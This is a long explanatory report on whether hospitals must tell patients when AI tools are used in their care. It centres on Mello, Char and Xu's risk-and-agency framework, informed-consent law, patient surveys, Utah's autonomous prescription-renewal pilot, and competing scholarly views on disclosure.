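# Michelle Mello on whether hospitals must tell patients when AI is used

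## What the law of informed consent requires and what patients say they want

American doctors and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read scans, predict complications, summarize research and write up visits. Under US law, whether they must tell the patient depends largely on the doctrine of informed consent, though some states have recently passed statutes on the question. Informed consent is permission from a patient who has learned what matters to the decision. Courts developed the doctrine mostly in cases about surgery, and it is awkward to apply to software.

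Michelle Mello, a professor of law and of health policy at Stanford University, has written on patient privacy and on surgeons who run two operations at once. Her lecture *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* covers who is responsible when an AI tool harms a patient. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, July 2025), a short article in the medical journal JAMA, addresses disclosure, which means telling patients that their clinicians use AI in their care, whether or not anyone asks their permission. It proposes a framework based on a tool's risk of physical harm and on what the patient could do with the information.

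Doctors have relied for decades on decision support tools, meaning software that gives a clinician a prediction, alert or recommendation to accept or reject. Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines interpret the heart tracing automatically. Rule-based risk classifiers use a few facts about a patient to assign a risk category, and UpToDate, a reference service, supplies summaries that doctors consult before they prescribe. These tools all affect treatment, but doctors do not usually mention them to patients. The article opens with the puzzle of why an AI tool should be different if a patient has no claim to hear about the ECG reader.

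One possible answer is that the newer tools differ in kind. Drabiak (2022), in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, contrasts early decision support, which applied curated medical knowledge and did not change on its own, with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data. Such a program may change its recommendations as new data arrive, outsiders may be unable to explain its reasoning, and some developers intend it to drive or replace the physician's judgment. These differences are real, but they do not hold for every AI tool. Drabiak also describes "locked" systems, which give the same output for the same input until a developer modifies them. Replacement is less of a worry with the tools that Mello and her co-authors discuss, because they consider only AI whose output a clinician reviews before it affects care. The difficulty of explaining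 a program's reasoning is harder to dismiss.

### Two standards for what a doctor must disclose

A patient who sues for lack of informed consent must prove more than nondisclosure. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, lists the usual four elements: the doctor failed to disclose a risk that the governing standard required her to disclose; the risk occurred; the patient, or a prudent person in the same position, would have chosen differently if told of it; and no exception, such as an emergency, excused the failure.

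The states disagree mainly over the first element. About half follow the reasonable-physician standard, under which a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same circumstances. The Kansas Supreme Court stated the standard this way in *Natanson v. Kline* in 1960. The rest follow the reasonable-patient standard, whose classic source is *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A young man had surgery for back pain, and nobody had warned him that it could paralyze him. The court held that the patient's right to decide sets the bounds of the doctor's duty, so the doctor must disclose whatever is material. A risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it in deciding whether to go ahead.

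That test is objective, so neither one patient's fear of computers nor one doctor's habit of not disclosing a fact determines whether the fact is material. The fact must also be significant to the choice to accept or forgo a treatment. Even so, most courts have read the test narrowly and look for disclosure of the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, and the risks and benefits of each. Some states go further and limit the duty to surgery and other invasive procedures. In those states, a doctor who prescribed a drug would have no legal duty to obtain informed consent, even if AI had recommended the drug.

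Mello and her co-authors describe the law using the reasonable-patient standard, which favors disclosure more than the alternative does but applies in only about half the states.

### How far the existing doctrine reaches AI

Cohen, a professor at Harvard Law School, wrote what he describes as the first in-depth study of how informed consent applies to medical AI. He begins with a man who has prostate cancer and must choose between active surveillance and removal of the prostate. His doctor recommends surgery and explains the steps of the operation, the benefit of eliminating the tumor, and the risks of impotence and incontinence. By the ordinary measure she has told him everything about the surgery, but she does not mention that she based her recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his age, his tumor size and other details in his record.

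Cohen tentatively concludes that in most cases like this the doctor has not broken the law. His main reason is that many things shape a recommendation without patients expecting to hear about them, including half-remembered lectures, the habits of colleagues during residency, recent journal articles and the last thirty patients the doctor saw. A doctor who recited them all would strike most patients as odd. If AI is one more such input, not mentioning it is lawful under either standard. The reasonable-physician standard is also hard to apply to any new technology, because no custom exists yet. The closest guide is what doctors do with older computer decision aids, and Cohen's lay impression, as he calls it, is that few disclose them. Mello and her co-authors present this comparison as a puzzle, but in Cohen's analysis it is some evidence against a duty to disclose.

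He then considers analogies that might support the opposite result. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient asked for one surgeon and a colleague operated instead, and New Jersey's highest court allowed the claim to proceed. An AI system that in effect makes the diagnosis might look like a similar substitute. The more automatically the doctor adopts the output, rather than weighing it with other considerations, the stronger the analogy. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), the California Supreme Court required a doctor to disclose a research and financial interest that might have affected his judgment. But that interest was unrelated to the patient's health, whereas hospitals, at least ideally, adopt AI to improve care. A few courts have also required surgeons to disclose their inexperience, though most have refused to do so.

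Cohen thinks an AI program that nobody can explain is more like aspirin than a Magic 8-Ball, the toy that gives random answers. A patient would surely want to know that a doctor had consulted the toy, but doctors recommend aspirin without telling patients that they have no idea how it works, and nobody calls that a failure of consent. The doctor needs good reason to believe that the program works, which she can get from a regulator's review or trial data without understanding the mechanism. This argument seems right, though it depends heavily on the quality of the evidence behind each tool.

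It also yields the most interesting of his exceptions. A claim becomes more plausible, in his view, when:

- the patient asks whether AI played a part and the doctor gives a misleading answer;
- the AI has an outsized role in the decision, or effectively makes it;
- the hospital uses the AI for a purpose that may conflict with the patient's interest, such as cutting costs;
- the doctor lacks good grounds to trust the output.

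Cohen says only that these cases are easier to ground in existing law than the rest, not that patients would win them. The other elements of the claim are still obstacles. The man with prostate cancer would have to convince a jury that he would have refused surgery had he known about the software, and that an undisclosed risk had materialized.

Courts have generally placed the duty to obtain informed consent on the individual doctor, not the hospital. Cohen finds one exception, *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), in which a Utah hospital let staff move a badly injured child on a ventilator that was in the building for a sales demonstration. The machine failed and the child died shortly afterwards. The state's court of appeals held that a hospital that authorizes the use of unfamiliar equipment under its control should have its own duty to obtain informed consent. Few courts seem to have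 adopted this idea, but a hospital that installs an AI tool without testing it on its own patients is in a somewhat similar position.

Five years later, in October 2025, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* that case law was still limited and that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure of AI use in most cases, though she too allowed for exceptions.

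### What patients say, and what that proves

Under the reasonable-patient standard, much depends on how patients regard AI, and Mello and her co-authors rely on surveys for this. In the abstract of *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Stanford Health Policy, 2025), they report that 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and that 70% to 80% had low expectations that it would improve important aspects of their care. Only a third trusted health systems to be responsible in their use of AI, and 63% chose "very true" for a statement that they would want notification.

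The first figure matches a result from Pew Research Center (2023), which surveyed 11,004 adults in December 2022. Pew asked about a provider who relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments, a scenario fairly close to Cohen's hypothetical.

The other three appear to come from a single survey of about 2,000 adults in June and July 2023, so they are less independent than they look. In Platt, Nong and colleagues' *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), 62.7% of respondents said it was "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important to them, and only 4.8% said "not at all true". The low expectations seem to derive from *Expectations of healthcare AI and the role of trust* (2025), in which about 20% of adults expected AI to improve their relationship with their doctor, 19% expected more affordable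 care and 30% expected better access. The 70% to 80% with low expectations are the remaining respondents on each item. None of the three items is about whether the diagnosis will be correct, which is presumably what a patient deciding on surgery cares about most.

*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) found that 65.8% of respondents had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. People with high general trust in the health system had about four times the odds of trusting it with AI, while correctly answering a factual question about AI made no significant difference. Some of the apparent distrust of AI may therefore reflect distrust of hospitals.

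A more recent survey also found that people want to know. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say over its use. Only 16% said that a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37% said no and 46% were not sure.

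The American Medical Association, the physicians' professional body, announced in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. This figure is not directly comparable with that 16%, because it counts doctors rather than patients and covers more than use. In the full results, published in the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the 81% stands for "any awareness or use". It combines the 72% who picked at least one item from a list of 17 uses with another 9% who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summaries of medical research and standards of care, and only 17% reported help with diagnosis. A doctor who reads an AI summary of the literature counts as a user, though the summary may never affect a given patient's care. There is probably still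 a large gap between what doctors do and what patients know about, and the 46% who were unsure are further evidence of it, but these surveys don't measure its size.

Even if most patients want to know when AI is used, that does not make the information material. The legal test concerns a decision to accept or refuse care, and people want to know many things that would not change what they do. In the Pew results, 81% wanted to be told if AI helped make a diagnosis, but 64% also wanted to be told if it ordered prescription refills, and 56% if it scheduled appointments. Few of them would probably refuse care because software had scheduled it. Mello and her co-authors are careful to write that many patients would "think differently" about care guided by AI, which is a weaker claim than that they would choose differently.

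Cohen suggests a more direct test, in which researchers give people the same medical recommendation with and without a mention of AI and compare how many accept it. He guessed that the mention would matter a lot when the decision is important and the AI predominates, and less otherwise. Even a clear result would not fully settle the legal question, because the standard is what a *reasonable* patient would find significant, and that is partly a judgment about what people ought to care about. People's responses may also change as AI becomes more familiar. *Healthcare exceptionalism in patient perspectives on AI* (2026) links comfort with health care AI more closely to views of newer and riskier technology, such as self-driving cars, than to views of familiar technology, such as fraud alerts. Routine disclosure by hospitals might itself help make AI seem as ordinary as the ECG reader, and so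 no longer material.

The surveys better support notification, which means telling patients without asking their permission. Platt and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion, arguing that health systems should now be working out when and how to notify patients. A hospital could agree for reasons of honesty or trust even if it doubted that any patient would refuse treatment after being told.

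## How Mello, Char and Xu decide whether to ask, tell or do neither

Mello, Char and Xu reject a policy of telling patients about every AI tool, even if most patients want to hear about AI. According to the summary of their article in the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, disclosing every tool is impractical and may not serve patients, because it could overwhelm them and erode their trust. The article instead proposes that hospitals ask two questions about each tool. The answers determine whether the hospital asks for the patient's permission, tells the patient without asking, or does neither. This account is based on the article's abstract and the slides from Mello's liability lecture, which credit the framework to the article.

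The lecture also lists four arguments against telling patients, each with a reply:

- Hospitals do not usually disclose other decision support. The reply is that AI is different and counts as material information.
- Patients care about a physician's judgment, not how she reached it. But knowing about the AI, like other evidence, may help them weigh her recommendation.
- Patients understand little about AI, though a clinician can help them understand.
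- Disclosure might create distrust. On the other hand, candor builds trust, and the use of AI will come out anyway if the patient sues.

The replies are not equally strong. A clinician can explain a tool only if she understands it and has the time. The point about lawsuits is more advice to the hospital than a reason based on the patient's interest, and Mello herself notes that few negligent injuries lead to claims. The strength of the first two replies depends heavily on the tool, which is a good reason to decide tool by tool. A patient may well want to weigh the use of software that in effect picks the treatment, but knowing that software drafts a doctor's emails is of almost no help in deciding whether to have surgery.

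### The two questions

The first question is how great the risk of physical harm is. On her slide, Mello divides it into the risk that the tool poses, the likelihood that its errors will reach patients, and the severity of the potential harm. Checking every output may make a tool fairly safe even if it errs often, but a tool that rarely errs may still be dangerous if nobody checks and the illness is deadly.

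The second question is whether patients have a meaningful opportunity to exercise agency. They could opt out of the tool, or they could change their behavior in ways that promote their own interests, for instance by seeking a second opinion or checking a record for mistakes.

The slide gives no rule for turning the answers into an outcome. A natural reading is that a hospital should ask when the risk is serious and the patient can really refuse, and should do neither when the risk is low and the patient can do nothing with the information. Telling would then suit cases where the patient can use the information but has nothing to consent to. Cases with one high answer and one low answer are harder to decide.

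Informed consent is largely about risk, but risk alone can't settle whether to ask for it, because asking permission makes sense only if the patient can refuse. If a hospital runs a tool on every inpatient's record and cannot switch it off for one person, a consent form offers the patient no choice. The form may leave her more worried and no safer, and the hospital may come to treat her signature as a safeguard. The second question helps hospitals avoid this. It also gives them a reason to offer a choice when the physical danger is small, provided that the patient can decline without losing much.

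### Judging whether errors reach the patient

How likely errors are to reach patients is probably the hardest part to judge. Mello's lecture includes a separate risk assessment that can help, though she designed it for managing liability. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) explain the assessment in prose, after reviewing 803 court cases and studying more closely 51 decisions on physical injuries from AI and other software.

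The assessment begins with the likelihood and nature of errors. Mello counts wrong output, clinicians' failure to follow correct output, and tools that fit badly into the clinical workflow. Next is the "catch opportunity", the chance that a clinician, the patient or another system will notice the error before it does harm. This depends on coupling (roughly, how directly an output leads to action), time pressure and whether anyone is in a position to notice the error. Mello and Guha add that it also depends partly on how much time people have with the tool and how much of its workings they can see. The assessment then considers potential harm, which depends on how sick the patient is and how important the tool's function is to her care. It also covers the chance that an injured patient would win compensation, which matters to the hospital's lawyers, but it is hard to see why this should affect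 what the hospital tells patients.

A clinician's review does not always catch a tool's errors. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), one of the cases that Mello and Guha discuss, physicians had the final say but followed the output of a heart-screening program that wrongly classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The patient died weeks later. In her slides, Mello warns hospitals about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. To answer the first question accurately, a hospital therefore has to look at what its clinicians do with a tool's output as well as what its policy tells them to do.

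### An ambient scribe and a sepsis alert

The slides do not apply both questions to either of the tools below, so this report applies the framework itself, and the resulting placements are not Mello's.

An ambient scribe records a visit and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to review. It may leave out a symptom or write down the wrong dose. In principle, the clinician has a good opportunity to catch such errors, having just heard the conversation and rarely needing to act urgently. In practice, clinicians may catch fewer. Mello and Guha asked in their original journal article whether clinicians would catch errors in notes produced by speech-to-text models. A commentary from the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) argues that they would not, because doctors already paste old histories into new records. This is plausible, though it is an impression and not based on data.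 Even so, most mistakes in a note would probably do little physical harm, with exceptions such as a missing allergy.

A patient has plenty of agency over the use of an ambient scribe. She can decline the recording, and the doctor can write the note as before. If she accepts, she can ask the doctor to pause the scribe before she raises something private, or read the finished note and report mistakes. The physical risk alone would justify a brief notice at most, but refusing is so easy that there is a good case for asking. Mello's slides reproduce a sample consent for an ambient scribe and credit it to the JAMA article, so she and her co-authors evidently expect some hospitals to ask. State laws on recording conversations may require permission in any case.

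VitalSign, a hypothetical tool in the same lecture, is nearly the opposite. It scans 60 factors in patients' electronic records every 15 minutes for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts the nurse when it predicts a risk of 25% or higher. Nurses previously screened patients at the start of each shift by observing them and using a simpler, less accurate calculator. In Mello's story, the tool sends no alert for Mr. Park, whose recent surgery and underlying conditions have made several of his baseline vital signs unusual. By the time his nurse, Ms. Dee, notices that he is deteriorating and calls a physician, he is severely septic, and he dies despite appropriate treatment.

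Mello tells the story to ask who is liable, but it is also a good test of the framework. The potential harm is grave and there is little time to correct a mistake. Human oversight also offers less chance to catch errors than the phrase suggests. A nurse can review an alert and reject it, but when the tool fails to send one, she has nothing to review. Unless she keeps checking patients independently, nobody oversees the tool's most dangerous errors. However, VitalSign predicts sepsis better than the old calculator did, and the average patient may well be safer with it. So it matters a great deal whether "risk posed by tool" means the harm from the tool's own errors or its net effect on patients, and the slide doesn't make clear which.

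Mr. Park has little to decide, so there is not much point in asking his permission. He could opt out only if the hospital could exclude a single patient, and he would then depend on the less accurate screening. The best reason to tell him is that his family might call a nurse sooner if they knew that the software can miss patients with unusual baselines. That benefit is real but probably small, and a general notice that the hospital uses AI would not provide it. Whether to tell him or do neither therefore depends on whether the hospital has something specific enough to say. Good practice by the hospital would protect him better, and Mello asks whether it should have told nurses to use VitalSign only as a supplement to existing screening, and what it told them about the tool's performance.

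### What a disclosure should contain

When a hospital does disclose, Mello lists six things for it to cover:

1. that it is using an AI tool;
2. what functions the tool performs;
3. the basics of how the tool works, including the clinician's role;
4. why the organization believes that the tool improves care;
5. the basics of how the organization monitors performance, including in subgroups of patients;
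6. where applicable, the patient's choices about having the tool used.

The fourth and fifth items are the most demanding because a hospital needs evidence and a monitoring program to write them honestly. Mello advises hospitals to get some of that evidence from developers by asking how closely the patients in the training data resemble their own and how the tool performed in subgroups. At Mr. Park's hospital, asking these questions might have revealed the problem with unusual baselines before it mattered.

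Mello also recommends that a hospital set an institutional policy on patient notification for each tool. An individual doctor may not know how the hospital monitors a tool and may be unable to turn it off. A policy also keeps patients of the same hospital from hearing different things depending on who treats them. If the policy is not to tell patients about a tool at the point of care, Mello, Char and Xu still want the hospital to be open about its use of AI and to involve patients in governing it, according to the Greenwall Foundation.

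Mello spoke with Roy Perlis, the editor in chief of JAMA+ AI, in an episode of the podcast JAMA+ AI Conversations dated August 21, 2025. Stanford Law School's *Navigating Transparency and Trust With AI in Health Care* reports that they discussed balancing informed consent against the need to prevent anxiety. Mello argued for reasonable investments in patient education and for a diverse "patient learning community" that gives feedback on AI tools. Such a panel could help with the second question. National surveys do not show whether patients could act on a given notice about a given tool, but a hospital could show the panel a draft and ask, though panel members will come to know more about AI than the average patient does.

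### The limit to tools with human oversight

Mello and her co-authors limited the article to tools with human oversight because, they said in July 2025, the use of autonomous AI in health care "is rare" (quoted by Stanford Health Policy).

Six months later Utah announced a pilot program in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. The program covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. She expected it would soon become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous system in medicine, and thought it deserved careful analysis because many patients struggle to reach a prescriber. Her reservations, according to Stanford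 Law School's 2026 summary of the article, included limited evidence from before the launch, no plan for independent evaluation, and terms of service that disclaim liability.

The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduces physician review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterward. After that, they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Human oversight, as the article uses the term, ends with the first stage because later reviews happen after the prescription has been sent.

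The pilot has moved more slowly than Mello expected. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Tanner (2026) reported on November 4 that it was still in its first phase and that a licensed practitioner authorized every request. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a commentary citing data the company reported to the state, says the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. It also describes the first threshold as 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would help explain the pace. The pilot therefore still falls within the article's scope, at least formally. Less reassuringly, a company executive told Fierce Healthcare for *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that doctors are still in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work".

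Evidence on the program's safety is thin. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic claims 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events, but a state review by ten volunteer clinicians is still under way. Thirteen of the renewals reviewed raised safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had already objected in a letter of April 20. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

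The two questions still apply once the doctor steps back, but the risk is higher because the pharmacist and the patient become the main people who could catch an error before it does harm. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, pharmacists learn that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician. Some of the drugs, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use, and researchers whom Nonalgorithmic cites found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see the results. The patient has about as much agency as a patient can have, since she sought out the service, can see a doctor instead, and can request a physician's review at any point. Together, the risk and her ability to choose favor asking her.

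The agreement provides for the patient's consent. Before the AI goes further with a request, Doctronic must also identify itself and tell the user that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share her data, and how to complain to the state, and she must acknowledge this. That covers the first item on Mello's list, and the right to a physician's review covers the sixth. But the disclosure clause does not require the company to say why it believes the program improves care or how it monitors performance. The clause also covers data use and complaints, which are not on Mello's list.

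Autonomous AI in health care is probably still rare, but the article's reason for setting it aside is weaker than it was in 2025. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names four Utah pilots and two health systems that have signed on, Intermountain and University of Utah Health. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the new pilots extend to acne care and postpartum physical therapy. An autonomous tool inside a hospital would be a harder case for the framework than Doctronic's website, because an inpatient who never chose the tool might face as much risk as a Doctronic user with no more say than Mr. Park had.

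## Scholars who want more disclosure and scholars who want less

When a patient like Mr. Park cannot opt out of a tool, Mello's framework may allow the hospital to say nothing. Some scholars think the hospital should tell him anyway, or should let him refuse the tool. Others think telling him does little good, and a hospital with doubts about a tool should fix it or stop using it. Most wrote before the JAMA article and did not address its two questions, so the comparisons below are inferences.

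### A right to refuse and a right to know

The Danish scholars Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed in 2020 that patients should be able to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they restate this as a right to have physicians make the diagnosis, though not a right to avoid all equipment that contains AI. Their justification is mainly political. A patient may worry that a few companies will monopolize diagnosis, or that AI will take control of key institutions, and refusing lets her act on that worry as a citizen. The worry must be rational, which roughly means that she can explain how society might end up in a bad state and informed people would find her explanation reasonable. A duty to disclose follows, because a patient can't refuse AI if she doesn't know it is being used.

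This right does not depend on whether the tool might injure the patient, so it would still hold if the answer to Mello's first question were that the risk is low. Ploug and Holm would also object to how she uses her second question, about patient agency. If patients have a right to opt out, a hospital that offers no way to do so has failed them, and it cannot use the lack of a choice as a reason not to tell them. This is a good objection because hospitals choose which tools to buy, and so partly determine how much agency their patients have.

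Ploug and Holm later found weaknesses in their own proposal. Refusing AI does not correct its errors, and the patient loses its benefits. As those benefits grow, patients will be tempted to stop refusing. Ploug and Holm now prefer a right to a second opinion, which the health system would have to provide, possibly from another AI system. That system would have to be independent of the first, because a locked system would repeat its own mistake. Patients would need to know how the AI uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs and how work is divided between it and clinicians. Mello's list of what to disclose covers most of this.

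Ploug and Holm also give reasons why regulators should not rely on risk alone, and most of these apply to hospitals too. Risk assessment protects patients as a population and may miss the danger to one person. It cannot predict how physicians' skills and habits will change once they have the tool, and it leaves the patient out of deciding which risks are acceptable. They still consider risk assessment necessary. In a 2025 commentary, they and three colleagues called for rights to an explanation, to a second opinion, and to give or withdraw consent, as the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* reports in its summary. The commentary also includes a right to refuse, but it is narrower than before and concerns diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without consent.

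Lee Rodriguez would require much less of hospitals. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), Rodriguez's Note in the Michigan Law Review, describes a hypothetical patient whose trusted doctor reports that an MRI scan shows no tumor, and who learns weeks later that an algorithm ruled out cancer. Rodriguez's proposed rule would require telling patients about AI once it becomes a "meaningful participant" in a diagnostic or treatment judgment. It would not require a technical explanation, a patient veto or an alternative without AI. Courts already treat the decision-maker's identity as significant when another surgeon steps in, a trainee takes part or an outside reader interprets a test. Rodriguez concludes that AI's role in a judgment is material under *Canterbury*.

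This view rejects the premise of Mello's second question, because it holds that the patient is entitled to know who or what judged her case even if she can do nothing about it. The view is attractive as ethics, since a doctor who signs a report as though she had reached its conclusion herself comes close to misleading her patient. The legal argument is weaker, because a fact that the patient cannot act on does not fit the *Canterbury* test well. Rodriguez could answer that the patient with the MRI scan can ask for another reading. But then that patient has agency in Mello's sense, and Mello's framework would also favor telling her. The two approaches differ mainly over tools like VitalSign, which arguably contribute to a judgment but give the patient little she can act on.

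Mello's own statements bear mostly on the right to refuse. In her slides, she tells hospitals to explain the patient's choices about a tool "where applicable", so she evidently does not think there must always be a choice. She could answer Rodriguez by citing the article's concern about overwhelming patients and its advice that hospitals be open in general about their use of AI. This reply is inferred, and it is only partly convincing, because the patient in Rodriguez's example would not learn from general openness what read her scan.

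### Fixing the tool first

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024) that clinicians have no ethical obligation to disclose their use of locked decision support tools, the only kind of AI he considers. He rejects four arguments for such a duty, based on risk, rights, materiality and autonomy. He leaves open whether disclosure would be wiser or kinder.

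Hatherley thinks some of the risks are exaggerated. For example, inputs altered to fool a system are mostly used for insurance fraud and are fairly easy to detect. He considers bias and poor performance in a new setting more serious, but thinks the remedy is to test the tool silently before clinicians rely on it, audit it for bias and monitor it afterwards, or else not use it. He argues that asking patients to accept the danger shifts responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who could reduce it. He warns that disclosure could become a "buffer" that lets them avoid accountability, and could make careless uses of AI look acceptable.

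Hatherley also sees a double standard, since nobody requires doctors to disclose their own implicit biases. Ploug and Holm had replied to this charge that training, teamwork and the threat of lawsuits already restrain biased doctors. Others had replied that clinicians tend to trust software too much. Hatherley answers that teamwork and lawsuits restrain AI too, and that experts often distrust algorithms and prefer their own judgment. The evidence on whether clinicians trust software too much is mixed. The physicians in the HeartWise case followed a program that was wrong. But in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026), a physician said that everybody hated the sepsis alerts and had worked out what to click to get past them. The comparison with doctors' biases also leaves out that patients know their doctor is human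 and can allow for human failings, but may not know that software is involved.

Hatherley's argument about materiality builds on Cohen's point that doctors do not tell patients everything that influences them. He adds that patients' preferences cannot determine what a doctor owes them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse care if they learned that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would still have no duty to tell them. He also notes that studies had observed aversion to algorithms in people who use them, not in patients whose doctors use them. He considers this aversion irrational, so he thinks a reasonable patient would not share it. The example of the gay doctor is a strong reply to anyone who thinks surveys settle the question, but it works less well as an analogy, because a tool's accuracy affects the quality of the advice and a doctor's sexuality does not.

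He finds the right to refuse too broad. He argues that patients have rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs partly by limiting treatment, but have no right to be exempt from it. Hospitals would also have to run systems with and without AI side by side. But his examples of AI inside MRI and ECG machines are partly irrelevant, since Ploug and Holm exclude equipment from the right.

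The autonomy argument concerns the values built into a tool. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, favored treatments that prolonged life over those that preserved its quality, and some patients would choose differently. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain such values too, and that a clinician who knows the tool's values can still discuss the options with the patient. This is true, but the second point applies only when the clinician knows those values.

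Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that consent can make permissible what would otherwise be wrong, but cannot make up for missing evidence that a tool works. Patients do not decide how a hospital sterilizes its operating rooms or buys equipment, and they are in no position to judge whether an algorithm is sound. Cohen thought a legal duty to disclose was most plausible where the doctor lacks good grounds to trust the output. Spector-Bagdady and London see the legal logic but reply that a patient's permission does not make it ethical to use a tool that the doctor has reason to think is faulty.

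Once a hospital has shown that a tool is safe, effective and fair, they would separate tools that patients can choose whether to use from those that are part of the clinical environment. A patient can decide whether to talk to a chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment, but neither she nor her clinician can typically opt out of a sepsis alert in the electronic record. Consent therefore suits only the chatbot. This distinction is very close to Mello's second question. The two authors leave open how hospitals should disclose either kind of tool, but they are less opposed to disclosure than Hatherley is.

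Both works reject the role that risk plays in Mello's first question. In her framework, a greater risk of physical harm favors asking the patient, whereas for Hatherley and for Spector-Bagdady and London it is first a reason to improve the tool or withdraw it. Mello would probably agree that this should come first. In her slides, she tells hospitals to match their adoption and oversight decisions to a tool's risk and to demand performance data from developers, so she does not offer disclosure as a substitute for testing. She could also reply (this is inferred) that testing never removes all the risk. Surgeons ask permission even for operations of proven value because the patient bears the remaining risk. The worry about accountability is harder to answer, since a hospital might well cite its notice in its defense after an injury. If the notice also describes how the hospital monitors the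 tool, as Mello recommends, the patient's lawyer can at least check whether the hospital did that monitoring.

### Positions in between

Sara Gerke, the law professor cited earlier on the case law, also offers an ethical proposal. According to Medical Economics, she favors "proportionate transparency", meaning that the more AI influences a treatment decision, the greater the physician's duty to explain it. Influence is easy to ask about, but it doesn't measure risk or the patient's agency. An ambient scribe, for example, has little influence on treatment, so it would need little explanation, even though a patient can easily refuse it and may have good reasons to.

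Susannah Rose, a bioethicist at Vanderbilt University, and Devora Shapiro of Ohio University published a framework in 2024 with the same three outcomes as Mello's. As Rose described it to Kusterbeck, a writer for Relias Media, the choice among informed consent, notification and neither depends on four factors:

- how independently of clinicians the AI acts;
- whether it suggests a change to the care plan;
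- how much clinical risk it introduces;
- how much administrative burden the consent process would create.

Mello, Char and Xu largely avoid the first factor by considering only tools with human oversight. On the second, Rose says that patients may not need notification if nothing in their care is changing, but when VitalSign misses a case of sepsis, the patient is in danger because nothing changes. The fourth factor covers a problem that Mello's two questions leave out, which is that a long consent process can delay care and confuse patients. Still, it would be troubling if a hospital let the burden of paperwork outweigh a serious risk.

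The burden of disclosure depends partly on its form. The emergency physician Kenneth Iserson, whom Kusterbeck also interviewed, thinks patients should know whenever AI contributes to a clinical decision, and that hospitals can usually inform them through the general consent form for treatment. Spector-Bagdady and London have little faith in such forms, which patients rarely read and must accept if they want care at the clinic.

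Two papers from 2026 come closer to Mello's second question. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* supports a right to decline AI but says that right is meaningful only when "a clinically reasonable alternative exists". *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns large language models, argues that hospitals should disclose material uses and accommodate refusals where feasible. It finds less merit in demands that a hospital keep separate staff or systems for patients who object. That limit on refusal seems sensible, since other patients would bear the cost.

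### What happens when patients are told

In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues tested the fear that disclosure lowers patients' opinion of their care. Between October and December 2023, they sent members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System three hypothetical exchanges with a clinician, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either physicians or GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had written the reply. The researchers randomly labeled the reply as written by a human, written by AI, or gave it no label, and the label was sometimes false. Of 2,511 members, 1,455 responded.

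Respondents rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher on a five-point satisfaction scale. But they rated a reply lower if the label said AI had written it, by 0.13 points compared with a label saying a human had, and by 0.09 compared with no label. Even with the AI label, 78% were satisfied, compared with 81% with no label. The drop in ratings was no larger for the possible cancer than for the refill. This doesn't fit Cohen's guess about important decisions, though the researchers note that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

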